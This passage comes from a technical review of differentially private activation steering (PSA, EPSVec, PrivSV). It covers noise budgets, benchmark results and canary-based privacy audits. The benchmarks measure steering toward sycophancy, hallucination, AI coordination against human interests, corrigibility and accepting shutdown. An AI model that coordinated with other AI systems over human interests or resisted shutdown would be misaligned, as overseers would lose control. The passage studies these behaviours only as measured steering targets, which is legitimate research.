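Two further rules make the mechanism practical. Under composition, an organisation that releases several results from the same data can add up their ε values and their δ values to get an overall guarantee. Under post-processing, further calculations on a private result can't weaken its guarantee unless they use the original data.

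### How PSA makes a private vector

PSA applies these rules to Panickssery and colleagues' difference in means. Each record is a demonstration with a prompt, a wanted completion and an unwanted one.

1. For each demonstration, compute the difference between the two completions' last-token activations at each chosen layer.
2. If a difference is longer than a threshold C, shorten it to C. Then divide every difference by C.
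3. Average the results at each layer.
4. Add Gaussian noise to each average, once.
5. When a user sends a query, steer with the noisy vectors at every token.

With C = 10, a difference of length 8 ends up with length 0.8, and one of length 25 ends up with length 1. No difference is then longer than 1, so the sensitivity is 2/n. Setting C to the length of the longest difference would avoid clipping, but C would then reveal something about the record that difference came from. Goel and colleagues suggest estimating C from a small public dataset.

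Only the last step happens while the model is in use, and it doesn't use the records. By the post-processing rule, the model can therefore answer any number of queries, of any length, without further privacy loss. The hospital can also calculate the privacy guarantee before anyone uses the system.

*EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to generate synthetic text. Many earlier methods protect the data during generation, so their privacy loss often grows with the number of tokens. EPSVec instead clips, averages and adds noise only once, then generates as much text as the user wants. Unlike PSA's vector, EPSVec's is the average difference between real private texts and texts that the model wrote on the same topic, so it captures what the model gets wrong when it imitates them.

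EPSVec steers base models because instruction-tuned ones produced more uniform text, and it gives them a few fixed examples to keep them on task. To choose the examples privately, it generates many candidates with the model, counts how many private texts are closest to each one, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts. On MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of real text, EPSVec improved on the next-best method by an average of 150% across four datasets.

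### What the guarantee leaves out

PSA protects only the records used to build the vector. It does not protect the data used to train the model's weights or the text a user types into the prompt. If a patient's history was also on a web page in the training data, the model could still repeat it. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. It steers models to disclose less private information in their written reasoning, but offers no formal guarantee for the data used to build the vector.

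The guarantee also doesn't cover choices the hospital makes by looking at its records in other ways. If it tries several thresholds or steering strengths on the private data and keeps the best, that choice depends on the records and also uses some of the privacy budget.

### Working out the budget

Goel and colleagues fixed the noise at σ = 0.02 and set δ to 1/(5n) for each layer, then calculated the ε that resulted. For a dataset of 1,000 demonstrations, Δ is 0.002 and δ is 0.0002, so

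ε = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ = 0.002 × 4.18 / 0.02 ≈ 0.42

The 7-billion-parameter models were steered at five layers, 11 to 15. Each layer has a separate vector made from the same records, so the five privacy budgets of 0.42 add up to about 2.1. The table gives the paper's figures, which round 0.42 to 0.4.

| Behaviour | Demonstrations | ε per layer | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
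| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.94 | 4.7 |
| AI coordination | 360 | 1.08 | 5.4 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 1.32 | 6.6 |

The smaller datasets get much weaker guarantees. At ε = 2.1, a given piece of evidence can be about eight times as likely with a record in the dataset as without it. At ε = 6.6, there is hardly any limit, since the evidence can be more than 700 times as likely.

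### Why steering works when the noise is longer than the signal

Across the 4,096 entries of a Llama 2 7B vector, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a typical length of

0.02 × √4096 = 1.28

Before noise is added, the average has a length of at most 1. It reaches 1 only if every difference was at least as long as the threshold and they all pointed the same way, so in practice it will be shorter. The private vector therefore contains more noise than signal. Its cosine similarity to the clean average is about 0.62 at best, and about 0.36 if the clean average has length 0.5.

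Steering can still work because the noise is spread over thousands of directions, while the signal lies along one. In any single direction, including the signal's own, the noise has a typical size of 0.02. If the clean vector has length 0.5, then 95% of the time the private vector's component in that direction is between about 0.46 and 0.54, so the model gets nearly the intended push towards the behaviour. The rest of the noise moves the activation a long way in total, but very little in any other direction that a later layer might respond to. This fits Raj's finding that random vectors of the same length as a steering vector had almost no effect.

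Large enough noise does harm, however. In tests by Guardieiro and colleagues, a random vector disrupted a model's refusals more than any of the designed vectors did. Increasing the steering strength doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise along with the signal. PSA draws the noise only once, so the same error is present at every token and never averages out.

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of entries in the steering vector, but the signal doesn't have to grow. A later method, PrivSV, therefore compresses the steering vector before adding noise.

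### How well the private vectors steered

Goel and colleagues tested PSA on the two-option questions that Panickssery and colleagues had used, which cover the seven behaviours in the table above. Myopic reward means preferring a short-term gain, and AI coordination means putting cooperation with other AI systems above human interests. The name "survival instinct" is confusing because the target behaviour is accepting being switched off. For every behaviour, a higher score means the model chose the target option more often. A successful hallucination vector makes the model hallucinate more, so the benchmark measures control over behaviour rather than improvement.

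Goel and colleagues tested PSA on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They report that PSA scored close to the unprotected difference in means, and consistently above the unsteered model in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They don't claim a consistent improvement over the unsteered model for Gemma, the smallest of the four. The table gives the percentage of target answers from Llama 2 at three levels of noise.

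| Behaviour | Unsteered | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.04 | σ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 65.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| Hallucination | 82.2 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| Refusal | 69.7 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Survival instinct | 45.0 | 49.2 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
| Myopic reward | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| AI coordination | 22.8 | 29.3 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| Corrigibility | 79.7 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 81.4 |

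At the standard noise level, the private vectors raised the score by 0.1 to 8.7 points. Doubling the noise, which halves ε, kept most of these gains. At four times the standard noise, the steered model scored below the unsteered one on four of the seven behaviours.

Heavy noise also damaged the model's ability to answer ordinary questions. With the sycophancy vector at σ = 0.02, Llama correctly named the capital of France. At σ = 0.06, a noise length of about 3.8, it replied to the same question with questions about France's currency, language, population and area.

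PSA also divides the differences by the threshold, so comparing it with unprotected steering doesn't isolate the effect of privacy protection. With C = 10, the vector is a tenth as long as the average of the clipped differences, so a steering strength of 1 isn't equivalent in the two methods. Goel and colleagues made a better comparison in a further experiment, clipping and scaling the differences in the same way with and without noise. The noise evidently had a small effect at σ = 0.02. With C = 10, it lowered the score by an average of about 0.6 points, and by at most 1.7. With C = 25, the average loss was about 1.2 points, probably because dividing by a larger threshold shrinks the signal while the noise stays the same.

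The threshold C can matter more than the noise. Without any noise, raising C from 10 to 25 lowered AI coordination from 36.2% to 32.1% and corrigibility from 91.4% to 88.1%. Setting C too low also causes problems, because it shortens the longest differences and changes the direction of the average.

Goel and colleagues also subtracted the vectors, which should make the target behaviour less common. In Llama 2, subtracting the private vector reduced corrigibility from 79.7% to 70.1% and refusal from 69.7% to 63.7%. PSA did better than the unprotected vector for only two of the seven behaviours, refusal and hallucination, although they write that PSA did better here.

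### Free-form answers and general knowledge

GPT-4 also rated how strongly each of Llama 2's free-form answers showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. Goel and colleagues present these ratings as evidence of text quality, but they didn't ask GPT-4 to judge how well the answers were written. The table shows the ratings alongside scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, on which the unsteered model scored 63.6%.

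| Behaviour | Rating, unsteered | Rating, no privacy | Rating, PSA | MMLU, no privacy | MMLU, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.45 | 1.57 | 1.47 | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| Hallucination | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.94 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| Refusal | 7.86 | 7.98 | 7.88 | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| Survival instinct | 6.12 | 6.50 | 5.92 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Myopic reward | 1.86 | 2.22 | 3.56 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| AI coordination | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
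| Corrigibility | 4.74 | 4.94 | 5.42 | 64.1 | 63.7 |

On four behaviours, PSA changed the rating by only 0.02 to 0.04 points, and the unprotected vector changed it by at most 0.12. Because the unprotected vector had so little effect for noise to reduce, the similar ratings are weak evidence that PSA preserves steering in free-form writing.

For survival instinct, adding the private vector moved the rating in the wrong direction. A rating of 10 means that the model is comfortable with being switched off. Adding the unprotected vector raised the rating from 6.12 without steering to 6.50, but adding the private one lowered it to 5.92. Subtracting the private vector lowered it further, to 5.12, so the vector still carried some information about the behaviour.

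On myopic reward and corrigibility, the private vector had a larger effect than the unprotected one. Goel and colleagues suggest that noise sometimes pushes the activations in a better direction, as other researchers have found when adding noise during training. The larger effect could also be chance, since each private vector contains only one draw of the noise, and another draw might do worse.

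On MMLU, PSA scored below the unprotected vector for every behaviour, but only by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Its largest drop from the unsteered model was 5.3 points, with the refusal vector. Steering accounted for 4.1 of those points and the noise for the other 1.2.

### Larger models lost less

Goel and colleagues repeated the refusal test on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The gap between private and unprotected steering was smaller in larger models on multiple-choice questions, free-form answers and MMLU. They conclude that making steering private reduces performance less as models get larger.

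Goel and colleagues suggest that the trend arises because larger instruction-tuned models already behave as intended and so depend less on the demonstrations. The length of the noise doesn't explain the trend, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model has 896 entries in each activation, which gives its noise a length of about 0.6, half that in the largest model.

If that is right, the result is less encouraging than it seems, because a model that depends less on the demonstrations is also harder to steer with them. Without steering, the 7-billion-parameter model chose to refuse 88.3% of the time. Subtracting the refusal vector should have lowered that figure, but it rose to 90.0% with the unprotected vector and 89.5% with the private one. Private and unprotected steering may have given similar results in this model partly because neither had much effect. The trend was measured on only one behaviour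 in one family of models, so it can't settle the question.

### Whether the guarantee holds

Goel and colleagues chose δ = 1/(5n) for each layer, so over five layers the total δ is 1/n. Dwork and Roth call values of this order "very dangerous". For example, a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability 1/n satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes one person per run on average.

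PSA does nothing of the kind, since its noise protects every record. The large δ comes from the way Goel and colleagues described that noise. The same noise satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, and a smaller δ just goes with a larger ε. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, worked out exactly which pairs. Gaussian noise is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

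Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

There is also an exact rule for several releases. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that a set of Gaussian releases gives the same privacy as a single release with less noise. To find that single release, square Δ/σ for each layer, add up the squares and take the square root. With 1,000 demonstrations, Δ/σ is 0.1 at each layer, so for five layers it is 0.1 × √5, or about 0.224. Putting this into Balle and Wang's condition gives much better guarantees than adding up the budgets:

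| Demonstrations | Total ε by addition, δ = 1/n | Exact total ε, δ = 1/n | Exact total ε, δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 290 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The dangerous δ is therefore easy to fix. With 1,000 demonstrations, PSA can offer a δ a hundred times smaller and still have a lower ε than the paper states, without any extra noise. For corrigibility, which has 290 demonstrations, the factor by which one record can change the probability of some evidence falls from over 700 to about 25. Goel and colleagues kept to simple addition because the usual alternative, the advanced composition theorem, gives worse results for so few layers. The exact rule for Gaussian noise avoids that problem.

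The formula for σ is also open to doubt, because Dwork and Roth prove it only for ε between 0 and 1. Goel and colleagues state it for every positive ε, as do Banayeeanzade and colleagues. PSA's budget per layer exceeds 1, at 1.08 for AI coordination and 1.32 for corrigibility. The formula lets the noise shrink in proportion to 1/ε, but Balle and Wang prove that for large ε the noise can't safely shrink faster than 1/√ε, so at some point the formula gives too little noise.

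PSA's values are well below that point. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the formula fails above an ε of about 7.5 when δ is 0.001, and above 8.0 when δ is 0.0001. PSA's δ for these two datasets lies between those values. Balle and Wang's condition also directly confirms the two guarantees, which the textbook proof doesn't cover. At the stated ε, the noise achieves a δ of about 0.000006 per layer for AI coordination and 0.00001 for corrigibility, well below the 0.00056 and 0.00069 that PSA needs.

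The guarantee protects each demonstration rather than each patient, which is a more practical problem for a hospital. If a patient's history supplied five of the 1,000 demonstrations, replacing all five could move the average five times as far as replacing one. At δ = 0.00001, the exact total ε for that patient would be about 5.0 instead of 0.82. To give every patient the stronger guarantee, the hospital would have to use only one demonstration from each, or combine each patient's demonstrations into a single difference before clipping.

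## Compressing the vector before adding noise

PSA limits what each record contributes to an average and then adds noise. This doesn't work for trained vectors, because they aren't sums of separate contributions from each record. Trained vectors often steer better than averaged ones, so *PrivSV* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to protect a vector however it was made. The method compresses the finished vector to 64 numbers, adds noise to those, and expands the result to full size.

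In their scenario, a hospital makes the vector and sends it to a company that runs the language model. The hospital doesn't trust the company with its patients' data, so it has to add the noise before it sends anything.

### How noise grows with the number of entries

PrivSV draws a noise vector Z with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖Z‖), where ‖Z‖ is the vector's length, instead of using Gaussian noise. This noise has a random direction and a length drawn from a gamma distribution. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*. For a vector with m entries, the average length of the noise is m/ε when the change to be hidden is one unit of distance.

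Yang and colleagues steered at six layers, 15 to 20. In Mistral 7B each layer has 4,096 entries, so the full vector has 24,576. At ε = 2, the average noise lengths are

full vector: 24,576 / 2 = 12,288

compressed vector: 64 / 2 = 32

As with PSA, most of the noise's length is spread over directions that have little to do with the behaviour. The amount of noise along the vector's own direction matters more. *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the typical amount along any one direction is about √m/ε, which is 78 for the full vector and 4 for the compressed one.

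Goel and colleagues tried clipping thresholds of up to 25 per layer in Llama 2. At a threshold of 25, a six-layer average would have a length of at most 25 × √6, or about 61. If Mistral's vectors are similar in size, noise of 78 would typically exceed the signal even along the signal's own direction.

Yang and colleagues tested this by adding the noise directly to the full vector. On two-option questions about seven behaviours, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B then chose the target answer 44% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

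Compression is less necessary with PSA because the size of its Gaussian noise along any one direction doesn't depend on m. The tradeoff is that PSA's guarantee, unlike PrivSV's, needs the small allowance δ.

### Compressing, blending and setting the blend

The compressor is a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder arranges the vector as a grid with one column per layer, so that it can use patterns across neighbouring layers. It then reduces the grid to 64 numbers, called the code. PrivSV adds noise to the code, and the decoder turns the noisy code back into a full-sized vector.

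To train the compressor, the hospital adds the decoded vector to a language model's activations and measures how well the model classifies public, labelled examples chosen to resemble the company's task. The hospital then adjusts the encoder and decoder, but not the language model, to reduce the classification error.

The second step corrects some of the noise by blending in a reference vector made without private data. GPT-4 writes synthetic prompts in the same format and on the same topics as the real ones. A real sycophancy question might introduce a 38-year-old PhD candidate by name and ask whether the model agrees with a claim about private firms. The synthetic version asks whether an AI should support a user's belief that conflicts with well-known facts. If X′ is the noisy vector and R the reference vector, the final vector is

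X_final = αX′ + (1 − α)R

R consists of the model's activations on the synthetic prompts, not differences between activations on contrasting prompts. It therefore includes whatever is common to the model's activations on any text, which a difference in means would have cancelled.

The third step chooses α by minimising the sum of two errors:

α² × m′(m′ + 1)/ε² + (1 − α)² × mε²

Here m is the size of the full vector and m′ the size of the code. The first term is the average squared length of the noise in the code. The second is meant to represent what the reference vector gets wrong. Setting the derivative to zero gives

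α = mε⁴ / (mε⁴ + m′² + m′)

The first term is exact for the noise in the code, though the decoder may stretch or shrink that noise before blending. The second term is much less well justified. The synthetic prompts don't depend on ε, so neither does the distance between the reference vector and the true one. Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the reference vector's error must grow with ε², because the noise error shrinks with ε² and one error falls as the other rises. The formula gives the best α for this objective, which may not be the best α for steering.

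### A guarantee that depends on distance

Local differential privacy applies when the owner of the data adds noise before sharing anything. It requires any two possible inputs, however different, to give similar distributions of outputs. At ε = 2, no output could be more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely for one steering vector as for another, so the output can preserve very little of a vector's meaning.

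PrivSV uses a weaker form called metric local differential privacy, in which the limit loosens as the inputs get further apart:

Pr[A(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[A(x′) = y]

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the inputs x and x′. At ε = 2, the limit is e², or about 7.4, for two inputs at a distance of 1. At a distance of 8, it is e¹⁶, or about 9 million.

The idea comes from location data, where an app may need someone's rough location but not their exact address. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) applied it to words, so that a randomly chosen replacement would probably have a similar meaning.

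The protection can be uneven. Asghar and colleagues imagine adding noise to people's home locations and publishing the nearest US state. The noise may well move a location in Kansas to another state, but it will usually move one in Hawaii into the ocean, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. A hospital whose vector is unlike the others would be similarly easy to recognise.

Feyisetan and colleagues warn that this ε is "in general incomparable" with the standard one. PSA's ε limits the effect of replacing one record, whereas PrivSV's limits the effect of moving a vector by one unit of distance. The meaning of PrivSV's ε therefore depends on how long the vectors are. If every vector were ten times as long and the noise stayed the same, ε would still be 2, but the noise would hide only a tenth as much.

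The same ε can therefore mean stronger or weaker protection than PSA's. Suppose a hospital averages the vectors from 1,000 records, each limited to a length of 61, and adds the noise to the full average vector. Replacing one record moves the average by at most 0.12, so the effective ε for that record is about 0.24, much stricter than PSA's 2.0. But PrivSV adds the noise to the code, so the effective ε depends on how far replacing a record moves the code, which the trained encoder determines.

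Yang and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the distance between full vectors, but adding noise to the code gives a guarantee in terms of the distance between codes. The first follows from the second only if the encoder never increases distances. They describe no limit that would ensure this, and training may well increase distances, because the decoder can more easily distinguish codes through the noise when they are further apart. Clipping the code to a fixed length, as PSA does with its differences, would solve this problem for a fixed encoder and give an ordinary ε comparable with PSA's.

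### Private data used before the final noise

*PrivSV* analyzes the privacy of releasing one noisy vector, which uses a privacy budget of ε. But the compressor is also trained on the private vectors, and Yang and colleagues say that k passes over them use a budget of up to kε. Ten passes at ε = 2 would use up to 20, yet the results list only 2.

The privacy loss may exceed even kε, which accounts only for the noisy codes produced during training. Each update to the encoder's weights also depends directly on the original vectors, and adding noise to the encoder's output doesn't hide that influence. The usual remedy is to add noise to the updates too.

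The hospital could avoid the problem by using a compressor built without using its vectors. Feyisetan and colleagues similarly require their map from words to vectors to be independent of the private data. Wu and colleagues suggest a random projection, which needs no training. However, a random projection from 24,576 numbers to 64 keeps only about 5% of a typical vector's length, so projecting back wouldn't recover much of its direction. Training the compressor on steering vectors made from public prompts looks more promising, because the compressor could still learn which patterns matter.

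The reference vector has a similar problem. *PrivSV* says in its overview that the method extracts structural features, such as format and topic, from the raw data, but says in its privacy analysis that this step needs no sensitive data. If few of a hospital's patients have a certain condition, the topic alone could be sensitive. Yang and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is for the company to supply a general description of the task instead of extracting features from the records.

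### Results at ε = 2

The main results cover the seven behaviours Goel and colleagues used. The tables give the percentage of target answers, averaged over ten runs. "Compressed, no noise" means PrivSV without the noise.

**Mistral 7B**

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Difference in means | Compressed, no noise | PSA | PrivSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70.3 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 63.5 | 55.6 |
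| Hallucination | 71.2 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 77.7 | 87.2 |
| Refusal | 70.1 | 83.8 | 96.7 | 47.7 | 97.9 |
| Corrigibility | 72.5 | 84.2 | 99.4 | 55.7 | 98.0 |
| AI coordination | 25.0 | 65.6 | 88.0 | 51.7 | 87.8 |
| Survival instinct | 54.0 | 67.4 | 88.1 | 63.6 | 83.9 |
| Myopic reward | 54.0 | 63.2 | 95.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

**Qwen2.5 7B**

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Difference in means | Compressed, no noise | PSA | PrivSV |
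|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70.6 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| Hallucination | 32.4 | 32.8 | 98.0 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
| Refusal | 89.2 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 62.3 | 94.0 |
| Corrigibility | 67.3 | 76.1 | 94.7 | 72.5 | 97.6 |
| AI coordination | 9.5 | 9.0 | 86.9 | 11.9 | 87.9 |
| Survival instinct | 51.0 | 51.8 | 86.0 | 52.5 | 75.9 |
| Myopic reward | 59.0 | 59.8 | 67.3 | 59.6 | 80.3 |

PrivSV scored higher than PSA in 13 of the 14 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception was sycophancy in Mistral, where PrivSV scored 55.6%, well below the unsteered model and almost the same as the 55.5% from adding noise to the uncompressed vector. The noise evidently overwhelmed this vector despite the compression. Noise also removed most of the gain on myopic reward in Mistral, lowering the score from 95.9% to 58.7%.

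A higher score than the unsteered model's isn't always evidence of steering. Unsteered Qwen chose the AI coordination answer only 9.5% of the time. Applying the uncompressed vector with noise added raised this to 47.2%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. PrivSV's 87.9% is too high to be explained by guessing, but PSA's 51.7% on the same behaviour in Mistral could be.

PrivSV was developed to protect vectors made by any method, including training, but all the vectors in these experiments were differences in means. *PrivSV* doesn't report a test on a trained vector.

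### Two sets of scores for PSA

In the tables above, PSA scored below the unsteered model in 5 of the 14 comparisons, including by 22 percentage points on refusal in Mistral and by 27 in Qwen. This clearly conflicts with Goel and colleagues' finding that PSA was consistently better than the unsteered model in both. Exact comparisons aren't possible because they show their main Mistral and Qwen results only in a bar chart.

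Different amounts of noise may explain part of the conflict. PSA's total ε was well above 2 for the smaller datasets. If Yang and colleagues held PSA to a total ε of 2 on every dataset, they would have had to raise the standard deviation of its noise from 0.02 to about 0.05 for refusal and 0.07 for corrigibility.

That probably isn't enough to explain scores near 50%. In Llama 2, the scores for both behaviours stayed slightly above the unsteered model's even when Goel and colleagues raised the noise to 0.08. For it to be enough, Mistral and Qwen would have to be far more sensitive to noise than Llama.

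The two studies also report different scores for Qwen without steering. Their scores on five behaviours are within about two points of each other, but on corrigibility Goel and colleagues report 41.3% and Yang and colleagues 67.3%. They also differ on survival instinct, at 32.0% and 51.0%, though the 32.0% may be a misprint, since all three of Goel and colleagues' scores with a subtracted vector were between 50% and 53%. Their test questions or prompts must have differed, so PSA's low scores may be partly due to the setup.

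### How much the decoder contributes

PrivSV without noise beat the ordinary difference in means in all 14 comparisons. In Qwen, the difference in means raised the average over the seven behaviours only from 54.1% to 55.6%. Compressing and expanding the same vectors raised it to 85.1%.

Compression can't add information about the private data, so most of this gain probably comes from the compressor's training. The decoder may have learned to produce vectors that steer well, much as training in Fu and colleagues' work turned a weak vector for visual relations into a strong one. A decoder can even learn to produce nearly the same useful vector whatever code it receives.

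Tests with other code sizes support this. On AI coordination in Mistral, PrivSV scored 87.8% with a code of 64 numbers and still scored 86.0% with only four, which can hold very little of a 24,576-entry vector once noise is added.

Yang and colleagues explain the best size as a compromise, because a small code loses information and a large one needs more noise. But without any noise, the AI coordination score still fell from 87.9% with 64 numbers to 54.4% with 1,024. A larger code has room for more information, so difficulty in training the larger compressor seems a likelier cause. (For survival instinct, the scores listed at size 64 are identical to the refusal scores in the main results, which suggests a copying error.)

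A simple way to measure the decoder's contribution would be to give the trained decoder a code of pure noise and steer with the output. If the scores stayed high, the private vector would be contributing little, and the company could train a steering vector on its public examples without any loss of privacy. Yang and colleagues took those examples from Wikipedia, and it isn't obvious how classifying Wikipedia text would teach a decoder to make Qwen favour cooperation with other AI systems.

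Comparing PrivSV with PSA therefore doesn't show which method protects a vector with less loss of performance. PSA adds noise to an averaged vector, which isn't expected to improve it, while PrivSV also trains on public labelled data, which could. A fairer test would use a trained decoder with PSA too.

The improvement was also much smaller in free-form writing. GPT-4's rating for AI coordination rose from 0.09 out of 10 without steering to 0.13 with PSA and 0.15 with PrivSV. For refusal, the rating rose from 7.88 to 7.92 with PSA and 7.99 with PrivSV. Survival instinct rose more, from 5.92 to 6.47 with PSA and 6.86 with PrivSV. Some of what the decoder learned may be specific to choosing between two listed answers.

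### The 1% blend

For Mistral at ε = 2, the formula gives

α = 393,216 / (393,216 + 4,160) ≈ 0.99

The reference vector therefore gets a weight of about 1%, and PrivSV should behave almost exactly like the compressor alone. Yet Yang and colleagues credit blending with large gains. They compared the compressor alone, a blend with α fixed at 0.2, and the full method. These are Mistral's scores on four behaviours, in per cent:

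| | Compressor alone | α = 0.2 | α from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reference vector | 0 | 80 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 74.8 | 76.9 | 87.2 |
| Refusal | 85.4 | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| Corrigibility | 87.4 | 96.3 | 98.0 |
| Survival instinct | 80.3 | 75.6 | 83.9 |

The reference vector could be long enough for a weight of 1% to matter, because it consists of whole activations, which are usually much longer than the differences between matched prompts. But compared with the blend that gives it 1%, the blend with α = 0.2 adds about 76 times as much of the reference vector and a fifth as much of the noisy one. If the reference vector were that long, the two blends should steer very differently, yet their scores were within 2.2 percentage points of each other in 11 of the 14 comparisons.

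Alternatively, the experiments may have rescaled the vectors before blending them, or used values of α other than those the formula gives. If each version had a separately trained compressor, differences in training could also explain some of the gains. Reporting α and the lengths of both vectors for each run would help narrow down the explanations.

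## What an outsider can learn from a privately steered model

A formal guarantee limits what any attack on a steered model can achieve, while an audit runs one attack and measures how well it works. Goel and colleagues audited PSA, which adds noise to an averaged steering vector. Yang and colleagues adapted that audit for PrivSV, which compresses the vector before adding noise. Both papers report little leakage. However, some of their figures don't follow from the formula they use, and the attack on PSA worked much better than the guarantee should allow.

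### Why tests based on loss don't suit steering

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the data used to build a system. The standard tests use the loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it.

Goel and colleagues argue that a steered model won't have a lower loss on the private records, because steering doesn't train the model and the records aren't in the prompt. They designed an attack that needs only text, since someone who only reads the model's answers can't see its probabilities anyway.

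*Leaky Students* (2026) studied a form of distillation in which a student model learns from feedback on its own answers, without seeing the reference answers. The student's new answers still revealed which examples the training had used, through signals that a test based on the loss on the reference answers can miss.

### A coin flip and an invented place

A canary is a made-up record that an auditor plants in the data and then tries to detect. In Goel and colleagues' example, a question tagged with the word "Vessel" asks where Velora is. The wanted answer is Vastraa and the unwanted one is Vellith. None of these places exists, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. The attacker later puts "Vessel", the anchor, in a prompt and looks for "Vastraa", the target, in the answers.

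The auditor prepares two canaries with the same anchor and different targets. Each round of the audit has four steps:

1. Flip a coin. On heads, add the canary with the first target to the demonstrations. On tails, add the one with the second target.
2. Build the steering vector and steer the model with it.
3. Give the model a prompt that contains the anchor, and collect 100 answers.
4. If the first target appears in more than a set number of answers, guess heads. Otherwise guess tails.

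The threshold was 40 answers for Llama 2 7B and 70 for Qwen2.5 7B. Goel and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds with the hallucination dataset. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of tails rounds where the attacker guessed heads, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of heads rounds where the attacker guessed tails. With a fair coin, each rate comes from about 500 rounds.

The coin flip makes the test fair because chance alone decides which record goes in. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares this design to a randomised controlled trial for that reason. If an auditor instead compared last year's patients, whose records were in the data, with this year's, an attack might tell the two groups apart by the names of new drugs. The auditor would then mistake that for leakage.

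### From error rates to an empirical ε

Differential privacy limits how much more likely any result can be with one record than with another. "The attacker guesses heads" is one such result. It happens with probability 1 − FNR on heads and FPR on tails, so the guarantee requires

1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Solving for ε gives the smallest value that is consistent with the attack:

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

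The same argument applied to guesses of tails gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR)

Both conditions must hold, so the empirical ε is the larger of the two expressions. For PSA on Llama 2, the FPR was 10% and the FNR was 19%. With δ = 0.001, the first expression is ln(0.809/0.10), or about 2.1, and the second is ln(0.899/0.19), or about 1.6. The empirical ε is therefore about 2.1, but the paper gives 0.6.

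The table applies the formula to every row in both papers. "Unprotected" means the ordinary difference in means.

| Audit and model | Vector | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | ε from heads guesses | ε from tails guesses | Empirical ε | Printed ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel, Llama 2 7B | Unprotected | 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Goel, Llama 2 7B | PSA | 10 | 19 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Goel, Qwen2.5 7B | Unprotected | 2 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
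| Goel, Qwen2.5 7B | PSA | 9 | 50 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Yang, Qwen2.5 7B | PrivSV without noise | 5 | 25 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Yang, Qwen2.5 7B | PSA | 9 | 50 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Yang, Qwen2.5 7B | PrivSV | 29 | 18 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

(In the audit by Yang and colleagues, "heads" means that the canary was in the data.)

The printed values for PSA, 0.6 for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen, match the column for tails guesses if the two models are swapped, which is probably what happened. The 1.0 for PrivSV is the value from heads guesses alone, which is smaller than the value from tails guesses.

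PrivSV's corrected figure is still below the stated budget of 2.0. The correction matters more for PSA, because Goel and colleagues conclude from the low uncorrected values that their theoretical guarantee is conservative. On Llama, the corrected value is slightly above the guarantee of 2.0.

An excess of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. *SnapAudit* (2025), which audits differentially private in-context learning, accounts for this by replacing each measured rate with whichever end of its confidence interval makes the attack look weaker. With 500 rounds on each side and 95% bounds, this correction lowers the value for PSA on Llama to about 1.8, which is consistent with the guarantee as Goel and colleagues state it.

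### An attack that worked too well

PSA's noise provides a much tighter guarantee than the stated one. The exact calculation explained earlier gives a total ε of about 0.52 for 1,000 demonstrations at the same δ, and an empirical ε of 1.8 is far above that.

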